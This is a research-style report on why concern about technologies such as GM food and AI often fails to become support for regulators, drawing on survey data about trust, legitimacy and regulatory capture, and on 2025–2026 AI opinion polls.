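# Why perceived technology risk often fails to translate into support for regulators

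## Perceived risk, trust and support for regulators: the terms and three hypotheses

Perceived risk is how likely and how serious a person thinks the harms of a technology are, whatever experts estimate. Opinion research on genetically modified (GM) food, radioactive waste, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) shows that many people fear a technology and want rules for it, but have little confidence in whoever would enforce them. People who see a large risk may therefore not support the body whose job is to reduce it.

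GM food in Britain is a well-documented case. In July 2002 the polling firm MORI surveyed the British public about five technological and environmental risks for the University of East Anglia (UEA). The pollster's summary, *Trust In The Government Low* (Ipsos), reported that 31% of respondents trusted the government to tell the truth about GM food, and 52% thought it distorted the facts in its favour. A second survey followed in 2003, around the time of a national debate on GM crops. *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon, 2004) reported that 79% of the 1,363 respondents thought GM food needed regulators separate from government, while 6% disagreed. These answers suggest that people wanted GM food regulated but doubted the government's fitness to do it. However, the 2003 question named no particular body, so we can't tell from it whether respondents would have trusted any actual agency.

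### Four meanings of "support"

A survey question about support for regulation can measure at least four different things, and reports of polls often run them together.

Respondents most readily support rules in principle, agreeing that a technology should be subject to binding rules when no enforcer is named. This is support for regulation in the strict sense, and respondents give up nothing by expressing it.

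Backing a specific measure is harder than wanting action in general. Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025) note that most people worry about climate change and want policymakers to deal with it, then ask people in four European countries about 16 separate policies. They argue that support for each policy should depend on how much better or worse off people think it will leave them. Earlier data also suggest that support depends on the measure. Kulin and Johansson Sevä (2020), in *Who do you trust?*, used three questions from the European Social Survey, on fossil fuel taxes, renewable energy subsidies and a ban on inefficient appliances. A general leaning towards climate policy explained only about half of the variation in the answers, and the rest came from the particular measure or from noise.

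Confidence in a named regulator is a judgement about an organisation and its record. In the 2002 MORI survey, no more than a fifth of respondents said the government was doing a good job on any of the five risks. Trust in scientists also depended on who employed them. On GM food, 67% trusted university scientists, while 37% trusted scientists working for the government.

The last outcome is acceptance of costs or new powers. For anyone trying to build a regulator, support means willingness to give a particular body powers, money or obedience. Someone can, without contradiction, want binding safety rules for AI developers, dislike the licensing scheme on offer, think the proposed agency hopeless and refuse to pay for it. Pollsters would count this person as a supporter if they asked only about rules in principle, but as an opponent if they asked only about the agency.

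### Direct and moderating effects

Trust could affect support in two ways. It might simply make people more favourable to regulators, worried or not, which would be a direct effect. Or it might change how much difference worry makes, in which case trust is a moderator. A short equation keeps the two apart:

Support = a + bR + cT + dRT

Here R is perceived risk and T is trust. The constant a is the support of a person who scores zero on both. The coefficient b is the effect of one more point of perceived risk when trust is zero, c is the effect of one more point of trust when perceived risk is zero, and d is the moderating effect. Because of the last term, an extra point of perceived risk adds b + dT points of support, so its effect depends on the person's level of trust.

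In an example with invented numbers, Support = 20 + 2R + T + 0.4RT, where R and T are on scales of 0 to 10.

| | Trust = 0 | Trust = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk = 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Perceived risk = 8 | 36 | 78 |
| Points added by the extra concern | 12 | 36 |

The same rise in concern increases support three times as much among people with full trust as among people with none. Concern still increases support at zero trust because b is 2. If b were zero, concern would have no effect on support among people with no trust.

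Low trust alone is not evidence of moderation, though it is often mistaken for it. Suppose everybody in a country scores 2 on trust. The equation above then reduces to 22 + 2.8R. A rival equation without moderation, Support = 20 + 2.8R + T, reduces to the same thing, so researchers could not use a poll taken there to tell the two apart. The equations give different predictions at other levels of trust. At a trust score of 8, raising perceived risk from 2 to 8 adds 31.2 points under the first equation and 16.8 under the second. A finding that most people worry about a technology and few trust the government is therefore compatible with a moderating effect of any size, including none. To test for moderation, researchers need to measure perceived risk, trust and support in the same people, or across places where trust differs.

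Even a clear moderating pattern does not show that trust is the cause. Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, distinguish the descriptive claim that concern has a larger effect among trusting people from the causal claim that raising a person's trust would increase the effect of that person's concern. Trusting people may also be richer, better educated or closer to the governing party, and any of these differences might explain the pattern.

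Their definition of a moderator also requires that the treatment (here, perceived risk) not affect it. Trust may well not meet this condition. *Trust in Government and Effective Nuclear Safety Governance in Great Britain* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 1,007 people in which those who saw more risk in new nuclear technologies also rated the government as less trustworthy. Distrust may make the technology look more dangerous, or people who think it dangerous may lose faith in a government that permits it. In either case, very worried people with high trust will be fairly scarce, and researchers need them to estimate d.

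### Trust, legitimacy and capture

So far T has been a single number, which is a simplification. *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines social trust as willingness to rely on the people responsible for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine and public safety. *Tangled Webs of Trust* (Hawkins, 2024), an interview-based study of fracking regulation, distinguishes two kinds of trust by the reasons people have for relying on someone. Competence-based trust rests on a regulator's perceived ability to protect the public, while motive-based trust rests on its perceived willingness to do so, including its honesty, independence and care for the public.

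The distinction between competence and integrity matters in practice because the remedies differ. A regulator that lacks expertise can hire engineers, but that will not help a regulator people think is dishonest. Beliefs about competence and integrity may also affect support differently. *Political trust and public support for climate policy in Europe* (Kulin, Johansson Sevä and Fairbrother, 2024) found that people in Sweden, Germany, Spain and Poland who thought politicians were competent were more likely to support climate policy, but found no such relationship for beliefs about politicians' integrity.

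It also matters which institutions people trust. Political trust is the expectation that government and politicians will act competently and honestly, but "government" covers institutions with very different jobs. Kulin and Johansson Sevä distinguish partial institutions, such as parliaments and parties, which make laws and which people expect to take sides, from impartial institutions, such as courts, police and agencies, which apply the laws and which people expect to be neutral. Across 23 countries, trust in the two types correlated at 0.63, a substantial overlap that still leaves plenty of room for people to think little of politicians and well of the police. An oversight body is any organisation that sets, checks or enforces rules for a technology, and it can be public, private or mixed. A public one would normally be an impartial institution, though partial institutions would create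 and fund it.

Legitimacy differs from trust. It is the belief that a body has the right to decide, even when one dislikes the decision. A person may accept the ruling of a court they consider mediocre, or admire an agency's engineers while denying that unelected engineers should settle the question. Pollak (1996), in *Government Risk Regulation*, explained why the question of who has the right to decide comes up so often with technology. Too little is known for risk assessment to be very scientific, so regulators fall back on conventions and professional judgement, which carry policy choices and cultural values. Once the public notices that, expertise alone won't establish a right to decide. According to Hawkins, trust affects whether people see a decision process as fair, and hence whether they regard the outcome as legitimate.

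Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry, or another special interest, and away from the public's. It can happen without bribery or lawbreaking. A captured agency may also be highly competent, perhaps because it recruits from the firms it oversees. Perceived capture is what matters for public opinion, and it can be high where actual capture is low, and vice versa.

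### Two dimensions of trust in risk regulation

These distinctions come mostly from theorists, and the 2002 British survey was a good opportunity to find out whether ordinary people make them. According to the UK Data Service's *UEA-MORI Risk Survey, 2002*, interviewers questioned 1,547 people aged 15 and over in their homes, in five separate samples of about 300. Each sample answered questions about only one risk: climate change, radiation from mobile phones, radioactive waste, GM food or genetic testing.

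Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, ran a principal-component analysis on the answers to find groups of items that rise and fall together. They found the same two dimensions in each of the five samples. One was general trust, which combined competence, care, fairness and openness. The other was scepticism about how the government makes and carries out risk policy.

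Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* reports the item-by-item results from the 2002 data. General trust accounted for 43% of the variation in thirteen items, and scepticism for another 16%. The statements that the government was competent enough to deal with the risk and that it listened to what ordinary people think had loadings of 0.80 and 0.79 on general trust (a loading is roughly the item's correlation with the dimension). Respondents therefore did not separate ability from goodwill in the way the theory does. The sceptical dimension consisted of three statements: that the government distorts facts, that it changes policy without good reason, and that it is too influenced by the relevant industry. The industry item loaded at 0.79 on scepticism and at only 0.06 on general trust. Suspicion of capture thus appears to have been a different attitude from low general trust, and a survey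 with only the question "how much do you trust the government?" would largely miss it.

The split between these dimensions should be treated with caution, because all ten items on the general dimension praise the government and all three on the sceptical dimension criticise it. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out, and that habit alone can separate favourable from unfavourable items. Taylor-Gooby's analysis of the 2003 GM survey gives further reason for caution. Among people with degrees, trust and scepticism correlated at −0.26, as one would expect. Among people whose highest qualification was the school-leaving GCSE or its equivalent, the correlation was +0.45, so those who trusted the government more also tended to be more sceptical of it. Taylor-Gooby's explanation is that people with little power to challenge the authorities may doubt them and still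 feel they have no alternative to trusting them. That could be right, but a tendency to agree would produce the same pattern if it were stronger among less educated respondents.

If the two dimensions are real, they allow for combinations that a single scale would miss, such as relying on a regulator while still checking its work. Poortinga and Pidgeon propose a typology that runs from full trust to deep distrust, and suggest that critical but involved citizens may often serve a society better than wholly trusting ones.

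They also found views of government surprisingly similar across the five risks. This may mean that people judge a regulator largely by their opinion of government in general. If so, they would judge a new regulator the same way before it had done anything. The study can't confirm this for individuals, because each person answered about only one risk.

### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that distrust of government stops concern from turning into support. A worried person has a reason to want action, but will back a particular policy or body only if they expect it to work and to treat them fairly. Kulin and Johansson Sevä argue that trust should matter mainly for people who are worried about climate change, because those who are not have little reason to support any policy against it. *Political trust and climate policy choice* argues that trust matters because it makes people more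 willing to accept personal costs, uncertain results and government intervention. Under this hypothesis, d is positive in the equation.

Some of the evidence that people cite for this hypothesis doesn't quite support it. In Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action*, Malcolm Fairbrother, who co-wrote a study of 23 European countries, calls political distrust a more serious barrier than denial of the problem. That could be true even if d were zero, because distrust could lower everyone's support by the same amount.

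Under the second hypothesis, c becomes negative if T stands for trust in companies, so lower trust goes with more support. People who distrust firms, or other people in general, want more regulation because they expect harm without it, and they may want it even from a government they believe to be corrupt. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) argues that such people prefer flawed state control to unrestrained businesses.

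These two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because they concern distrust of different parties and often different outcomes. A person who distrusts both AI companies and the government might demand strict rules but oppose funding the agency that would apply them. The hypotheses conflict directly over support for a specific public regulator, which distrust of firms should increase and distrust of the state should reduce.

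The third hypothesis is that trust matters little once perceived risk is known. People want a technology controlled if they think it is dangerous and are indifferent otherwise, and their opinion of the authorities makes hardly any difference. Both c and d are then close to zero. As background, *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (Sjöberg, 2001) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between trust and perceived risk, so either one accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other. Sjöberg suggests the correlation is weak because people see clear limits to what science and experts know, so even an honest expert can't fully reassure them.

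This is indirect support at best, because Sjöberg's figure concerns whether trust predicts perceived risk, and a weak link there is compatible with trust having a large effect on support, or a large moderating one. More directly, Kulin and Johansson Sevä report that most earlier studies looking for a moderating effect of political trust on environmental attitudes either found none or had inconclusive results. They suspect that the questions were too broad to detect one. *Trust and Risk Perception*, a literature review by Siegrist (2021), concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group surveyed, and that most of the studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause.

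## What polls on AI show: wide demand for rules and low confidence in government

Polls from 2025 and 2026, mostly in the United States, show that large majorities want more regulation of AI and that large majorities doubt the government will regulate it well. Few pollsters ask the same people about the risks of AI, their trust in government and their support for regulation, and publish the answers together, so most polls can't be used to test the three hypotheses directly.

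### Demand for more regulation

Between February 17 and March 20, 2026, the research company SSRS surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens for the University of Pennsylvania. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) chose "too little".

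Other pollsters have asked similar questions in different words. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 adults. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a survey from early October, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on September 30. The Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50) surveyed all 50 states in 2025, and its results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of AI data.

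| Survey | Date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–Mar 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | Oct 2026 | The government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% |
| Navigator Research | Oct 2026 | Wants more regulation of AI | 66% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept 2026 | AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% |
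| CHIP50, in Stanford HAI | 2025 | Federal regulation of AI will not go far enough | 41% |

Wording probably accounts for much of the spread from 41% to 86%. CHIP50 let people answer "not sure", and about a third did. Of those who took a side, 60% feared too little regulation and 40% too much. At the other end, Quinnipiac asked whether people support a requirement that sounds reasonable, without naming who would enforce it. In the Annenberg poll, someone who likes the rules already in place would answer "about the right amount". The 65% therefore counts only people who want more regulation than there is now, and some of the remaining 35% also support regulation.

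Demand for regulation rises with concern about AI, but many optimists want more regulation too. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be "very negative" said the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected good and bad in equal measure and 43% of those who expected a "very positive" impact. In Navigator's October survey, two-thirds of respondents wanted more regulation, though 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably (Navigator Research, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, 2026).

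So for AI, perceived risk does translate into support for rules in principle. Any failure to translate must occur when people consider who will make and enforce those rules.

### Low confidence in the government that would regulate

The most direct measure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had "not too much" or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. A smaller share, 59%, lacked confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, unchanged from 2024.

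CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports a similar figure from a different question. In a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults from May 13 to 15, 2026, two-thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure AI is used appropriately. Majorities in every age group and education level agreed.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would do a good job with AI, 39% said they trusted neither, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. But Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported from the same poll that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to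 keep AI under human control.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, completed in early October, gives a better idea of what the complaint is. According to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅*, from the Taiwanese news site Yam News (2026), 57% said the Trump administration did not take the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress. These voters doubt the government's willingness to act, which Hawkins would call a matter of motive, not competence. The Pew question doesn't distinguish the two. A person may lack confidence in the government to "regulate effectively" because they think officials don't understand AI or don't intend to regulate it.

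Saying that the government has done too little is already a criticism of the government. Some of the people who tell Annenberg that there is too little regulation and those who tell Pew that they have no confidence in the government may therefore be expressing the same opinion. If so, the apparent paradox that people want the government to act but don't trust it arises partly because the two polls ask about the same thing. Some of this distrust could then fade if the government acted, unlike distrust based on a belief that officials are incompetent or corrupt.

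Some of the low confidence may reflect distrust of government in general and have little to do with AI. Pew Research Center, which published *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, has also found that general trust in the US government is close to its lowest in the nearly seven decades since the National Election Study first asked about it.

Companies are trusted no more than the government overall, though which ranks lower depends on the question. In the USC survey, 71% said they did not trust big tech companies "at all" to do what is best for society in developing data centers, against 59% for the national government. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in Pew's data, more people doubted the government than the companies, and in Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, AI companies had a net trust score of −14 for using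 AI responsibly, which was still better than the federal government's. Perhaps people doubt companies' motives more than the government's, but doubt the government's effectiveness more than companies'. This is a guess, because the polls also covered different firms and tasks.

Many Americans distrust both sides, and these are the people for whom the first two hypotheses make opposite predictions about a public AI regulator.

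### How many people hold both views

Annenberg and Pew surveyed different people, so their results don't show how many people both want more regulation and lack confidence in the government. If a single sample had given both answers, 65% would want more regulation and 67% would lack confidence. The 35% who did not want more regulation could account for at most 35 points of the 67, so at least 32% of the sample would hold both views. The overlap could be no larger than 65%, the smaller of the two shares. If the two opinions were unrelated, it would be about 44%.

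The result of the same calculation differs widely by party. Among Democrats, 77% told Annenberg that the government had done too little, and 74% told Pew that they lacked confidence, so at least 51% would hold both views. Among Republicans, the figures were 53% and 61%, so the minimum is 14%. The comparison is reasonable because both pollsters count independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

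In the USC survey, the same people answered questions on both subjects. 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 59% did not trust the national government at all on data centers, so at least 35% gave both answers. The comparison is imperfect because the trust question was about data centers and the 59% includes only people who chose the most negative answer. Still, it is safe to say that about a third of Americans or more want the government to do more about AI but have little faith in it.

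These results don't show whether distrust weakens the effect of concern on support for regulation. Three invented countries each have 1,000 people, of whom 600 worry about AI and 600 distrust the government. In each country, 400 people do both, 200 only worry about AI, 200 only distrust the government, and 200 do neither. The table gives the share of each group that wants more regulation.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
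|---|---|---|---|
| Worried and distrustful (400 people) | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Worried and trusting (200) | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Unworried and distrustful (200) | 40% | 45% | 35% |
| Unworried and trusting (200) | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| Points that worry adds among the distrustful | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Points that worry adds among the trusting | 40 | 55 | 25 |

In country A, distrust makes no difference to the effect of worry on support for regulation. In country B, distrust cuts that effect almost in half, and in country C, distrust doubles it. Yet a pollster would publish the same headline figures in all three: 60% worried, 60% distrustful and 64% in favour of more regulation. The breakdown by worry is also identical, with 80% of worried people and 40% of unworried people wanting more regulation. Annenberg published this kind of breakdown, so the 40-point gap it found between pessimists and optimists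 can't show whether distrust changes the effect of worry. Showing that would require a breakdown by worry and trust together.

Annenberg asked how much regulation people want and Pew asked how confident they are in the regulator, but neither asked whether people would give a particular agency powers or money. *More Anxious than Hopeful*, by Navigator Research, reports that people most trust independent experts, outside both government and the industry, to regulate AI. This suggests who people would like to hold those powers, but it doesn't show whether they would be willing to fund a regulator.

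### Trust in government on AI in other countries

Americans were the least likely to trust their government to regulate AI responsibly in an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between March 21 and April 4, 2025. In the results that Stanford HAI reproduces, 31% of Americans expressed this trust, compared with an average of 54%. The share was 32% in Japan, 33% in Hungary and about 40% in Britain and Canada. It was highest in Indonesia (76%) and Singapore (81%).

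Pew's survey of 25 countries in the first half of 2025 found noticeably higher trust than Ipsos did. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The median across countries was 55%, with a range from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Ipsos didn't survey Greece, so America's last place in the Ipsos ranking depends partly on which countries took part.

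The two surveys' results also differ outside the United States. In Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, about two-thirds or more of Pew's respondents trusted their country to regulate AI, while fewer than half of Ipsos's respondents trusted their government to do so. Differences in sampling could explain the gap, but so could the wording. Ipsos asked about "government", which may bring to mind the politicians in office, while Pew asked about the country, which might also include its courts and agencies. If the wording is responsible, the gap would fit Kulin and Johansson Sevä's finding that people can have a low opinion of politicians but a high opinion of impartial institutions. Figures for "trust in government to regulate AI" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact question.

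According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 53% trusted the European Union (EU) to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country, but only 13% trusted China.

These judgements appear to rest largely on people's general opinion of the country or bloc. Among Poles with a favourable view of the EU, 61% trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Few respondents are likely to have known much about how any of these governments regulates AI, so it makes sense that they relied on an overall impression. Poortinga and Pidgeon's British results are consistent with this.

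Pew's data also show that trust in regulation is related to concern about AI. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in 19 of the 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece the difference was 35 points. The people who most want protection from AI therefore tend to have the least confidence that they will get it. This pattern does not always hold. About half of Australians were mainly concerned about AI, close to the share in Greece, but most Australians trusted their country to regulate it.

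Pew could not make this comparison for Americans because it asked 3,605 of them about trust in March and a separate sample of 5,023 about concern in June.

### The partisan reversal in the United States

Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, but by February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term, Democrats were more doubtful. The table shows Gottfried and colleagues' figures for the share of each party with little or no confidence in government.

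| | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively: Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Government to regulate AI effectively: Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly: Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly: Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

The obvious explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. The timing supports this, because the parties switched order before the new administration had much time to build a record. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, though the wording differed from the 2024 question. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were also more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate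 AI.

Party explains only part of the change. If the two parties had traded places, Republicans would have fallen to 54% and Democrats would have risen to 70%. Instead, they ended up at 61% and 74%. Something also made people in general about five points more doubtful, the same as the rise in the national total.

The figures for companies are a bigger complication, because an election doesn't change who runs them. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans saw companies in about the same way, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more doubtful. The partisan gap on companies moved by 13 points over that period, while the gap on government moved by 29, from 16 points more doubt among Republicans to 13 points more among Democrats. If whatever changed opinions of companies had an equal effect on opinions of government, the change of president would account for about 16 of the 29 points. It would account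 for more if Democrats came to distrust AI companies because they see them as allies of the White House.

Policy changed along with the president, which makes its effect on confidence harder to separate from that of party loyalty. Trump has resisted slowing AI down, and the safety principles he announced with several leading developers in autumn 2026 were voluntary, with no stated consequences for companies that ignore them. Democrats who lack confidence in the government may be reacting to that record rather than to the president's party. Party loyalty also can't explain why a third of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the administration didn't take AI risks seriously enough.

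Annenberg's survey suggests that AI is still less partisan than most issues, though the partisan gap is large. Annenberg asked respondents whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the largest share for any of the eight. But 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better.

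The president's party therefore seems to explain much of the reversal in which party's supporters have less confidence, but little of why a majority lacks confidence under either party. Most Democrats lacked confidence even under a Democratic president, and most Republicans lack it even under a Republican one.

Because of this reversal, a simple correlation between distrust of government and support for regulation can't show how one affects the other. In 2026 Democrats are both more distrustful and more eager for regulation, which would make it look as if distrust increases demand for rules. If Democrats were also keener on regulation in 2024, when they were the more trusting party, the same calculation would have suggested the opposite.

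### What different groups doubt

People who oppose big government would be an important test, because they might reject any regulator on principle. The published results don't break answers down by views on the size of government, and party is a poor substitute. Republicans are less keen on AI regulation than Democrats but still favour it: 53% said "too little" in the Annenberg survey, 61% supported more regulation in Navigator's poll and stricter rules in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and 68% said "too little" in USC's. The share of Republicans with doubts about the government fell by nine points after a Republican took over. At least that portion seem to have objected in 2024 to the people in charge, not to regulation by the state. It is unknown how many of the 61% who still had doubts object on principle.

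Groups that have experienced state surveillance or discrimination have good reason to ask what an AI regulator would do with its powers. The closest evidence on this is CHIP50's breakdown by race. Among white respondents, 44% feared that federal AI regulation would not go far enough, while 25% feared it would go too far. Black respondents split almost evenly (32% and 34%), and Hispanic respondents nearly as evenly (36% and 32%).

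The survey asked about the reach of regulation, not about trust, so it doesn't show that Black Americans are wary of giving the state more power over technology. People who answered "too far" might have been thinking of surveillance or of losing a useful tool. Age may also be a factor, since people under 30 gave similar answers (35% said "too far"), compared with 16% of people over 65. To find out whether distrust explains these answers, a pollster would have to ask these groups about their dealings with the police or welfare agencies and then about a specific regulator.

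People also worry about the government's own use of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters opposed letting the US government use AI to decide on military targets, up from 49% in August 2025. Someone who thinks the government's use of AI is dangerous might still want it to regulate companies, or might think it should do neither. Poll questions about trust in government "on AI" mix these attitudes together.

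Rural Americans come closest to showing high concern about AI without high demand for regulation. In Morning Consult's report, 48% of them did not trust AI at all, about double the urban share. In CHIP50, however, 39% of rural respondents thought regulation would not go far enough, roughly the national average and nearly the same as in cities (38%). Older Americans distrusted AI just as much, but 51% of those aged 65 and over wanted regulation to go further. Rural distrust of AI therefore does not appear to turn into demand for federal rules, and distrust of the federal government is an obvious possible explanation. But the figures come from two surveys with different questions, so they are only tentative evidence.

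Education and support for populist parties, which often campaign against experts and officials, are the available proxies for distrust of experts. In 19 countries, people with less education were less likely to trust the EU to regulate AI. In Britain, 49% of people without a postsecondary education trusted it, against 67% of those with one. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. However, supporters of such parties in Europe were generally more willing than other people to trust the United States. If they disliked all regulation by experts, they should have trusted both less. More likely, they dislike the EU and feel some affinity with the Trump administration. These polls don't show whether people who distrust scientists and technical specialists would accept an AI regulator staffed by them, even though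 Americans as a whole find a panel of independent experts the most trustworthy regulator.

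## Surveys that measure risk, trust and policy preferences in the same people

Surveys that ask the same people about risk, trust and policy preferences suggest that perceived risk predicts support for restricting AI much better than trust in government does. Trust in government seems to matter more when people have to say who should regulate AI. The two main AI studies don't test whether trust changes the effect of perceived risk, so the first hypothesis is still largely untested for AI.

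The gap between wanting AI controlled and trusting the government to do it predates ChatGPT. In a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), 82% agreed that AI and robots need careful management, but only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public's interest. At least 56% must therefore have wanted careful management without expressing that confidence, by the same subtraction as for the Annenberg and Pew polls. Zhang and Dafoe also found that trust in the organisations that build AI didn't predict support for developing it, which is different from support for regulating it.

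### Risk and trust in an American survey

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) addressed the question more directly, using the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 US adults answered between May and July 2023. The paper measured perceived risk by averaging people's agreement, on a seven-point scale, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots and AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the USA, and future generations.

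The milder of the two measures of support was for slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. The stronger was for banning AI that is smarter than humans, the data centers needed to train it, and sentient AI. Both go further than agreement that AI needs rules, but neither measures whether people would give powers or money to a particular agency.

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for both slowing AI and bans. The researchers controlled for demographics, political orientation, exposure to AI, and trust in government, AI companies and AI itself. A person one standard deviation higher in perceived risk (about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale) was 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher in support for bans, or about 0.8 and 1.0 points on the seven-point scales. Adding perceived risk to a model that already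 contained the three kinds of trust raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for slowing AI and from 20% to 46% for bans.

The corresponding figures for trust in government were only 0.16 and 0.12, and even these may overstate the role of trust. The measure averaged three questions, two of which asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. A person could answer yes to both and still think the government dishonest. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question that mentions trust, the figure fell to 0.08 for both outcomes, which is statistically significant but very small.

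The belief that governments are able to regulate AI may matter more for people's support for regulation than their trust in governments. This would fit the European finding that beliefs about politicians' competence predict support for climate policy, while beliefs about their integrity don't. One plausible reason is that people see little point in backing a rule they think nobody can enforce.

The results for companies only weakly support the second hypothesis. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI (−0.14), but trust had no clear relationship with support for bans once the researchers accounted for perceived risk.

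### Why the sign for trust in government changes

The figure for trust in government is small and positive, but before any controls, Americans who trusted government more were less likely to support restrictions on AI. The table shows how the relationship changes as Bullock and colleagues add controls.

| Measure of trust in government | Outcome | No controls | Controls for demographics, trust in companies and trust in AI | Perceived risk added |
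|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trust question | Slowing AI | −0.28 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Single trust question | Bans | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Three-question average | Slowing AI | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Three-question average | Bans | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The sign changes because trusting people tend to trust everyone involved. Trust in government correlated at 0.68 with trust in AI companies and at 0.62 with trust in AI itself, and people who trust companies and AI see less need for restrictions. If we ignore the demographic controls, which matter little here, we can rebuild the raw correlation for slowing AI from its parts:

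0.09 + (0.68 × −0.21) + (0.62 × −0.38) = −0.29

The first term is the relationship between trust in government and support, with trust in companies and trust in AI held constant. The second is the part that comes through trust in companies, which has a coefficient of −0.21 in this model, and the third is the part that comes through trust in AI, which has a coefficient of −0.38. The three terms add up to almost exactly the −0.28 in the table. For bans, the same sum gives −0.21, compared with −0.20 in the table.

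The negative correlation correctly shows that an AI regulator's supporters will not come mainly from the people who trust the government most, because those people also tend to be relaxed about AI. The positive coefficient shows that, among people equally wary of AI and of the companies, those who trust the government more are slightly more supportive of restrictions. The coefficient is more relevant to the first hypothesis, since a campaign to make a regulator more trustworthy would presumably not aim to increase trust in AI companies as well.

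But the controls could also remove too much, and the survey can't show whether they do. Some people may trust AI products because they trust the government to keep dangerous ones off the market. Their trust in government would then reduce their demand for restrictions by increasing their trust in AI, and a model that holds trust in AI constant would leave out that part of the effect.

The question's wording may explain some of the overlap. Respondents were told that AI systems have many parts, then asked how much they trusted each part, including governments and companies. Those who liked AI may have given every part a good score without thinking much about the government.

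### Seven countries and a choice of regulator

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no clear relationship between trust in government and support for AI regulation. Their December 2025 survey covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the lowest national average was 4.77, in India.

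People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as more of an opportunity, after controlling for demographics, knowledge of AI, ideology and trust. This difference is substantial, but no bigger than the gap between people with high and low education (0.66). People with high confidence in their government scored only 0.12 points higher than people with low confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

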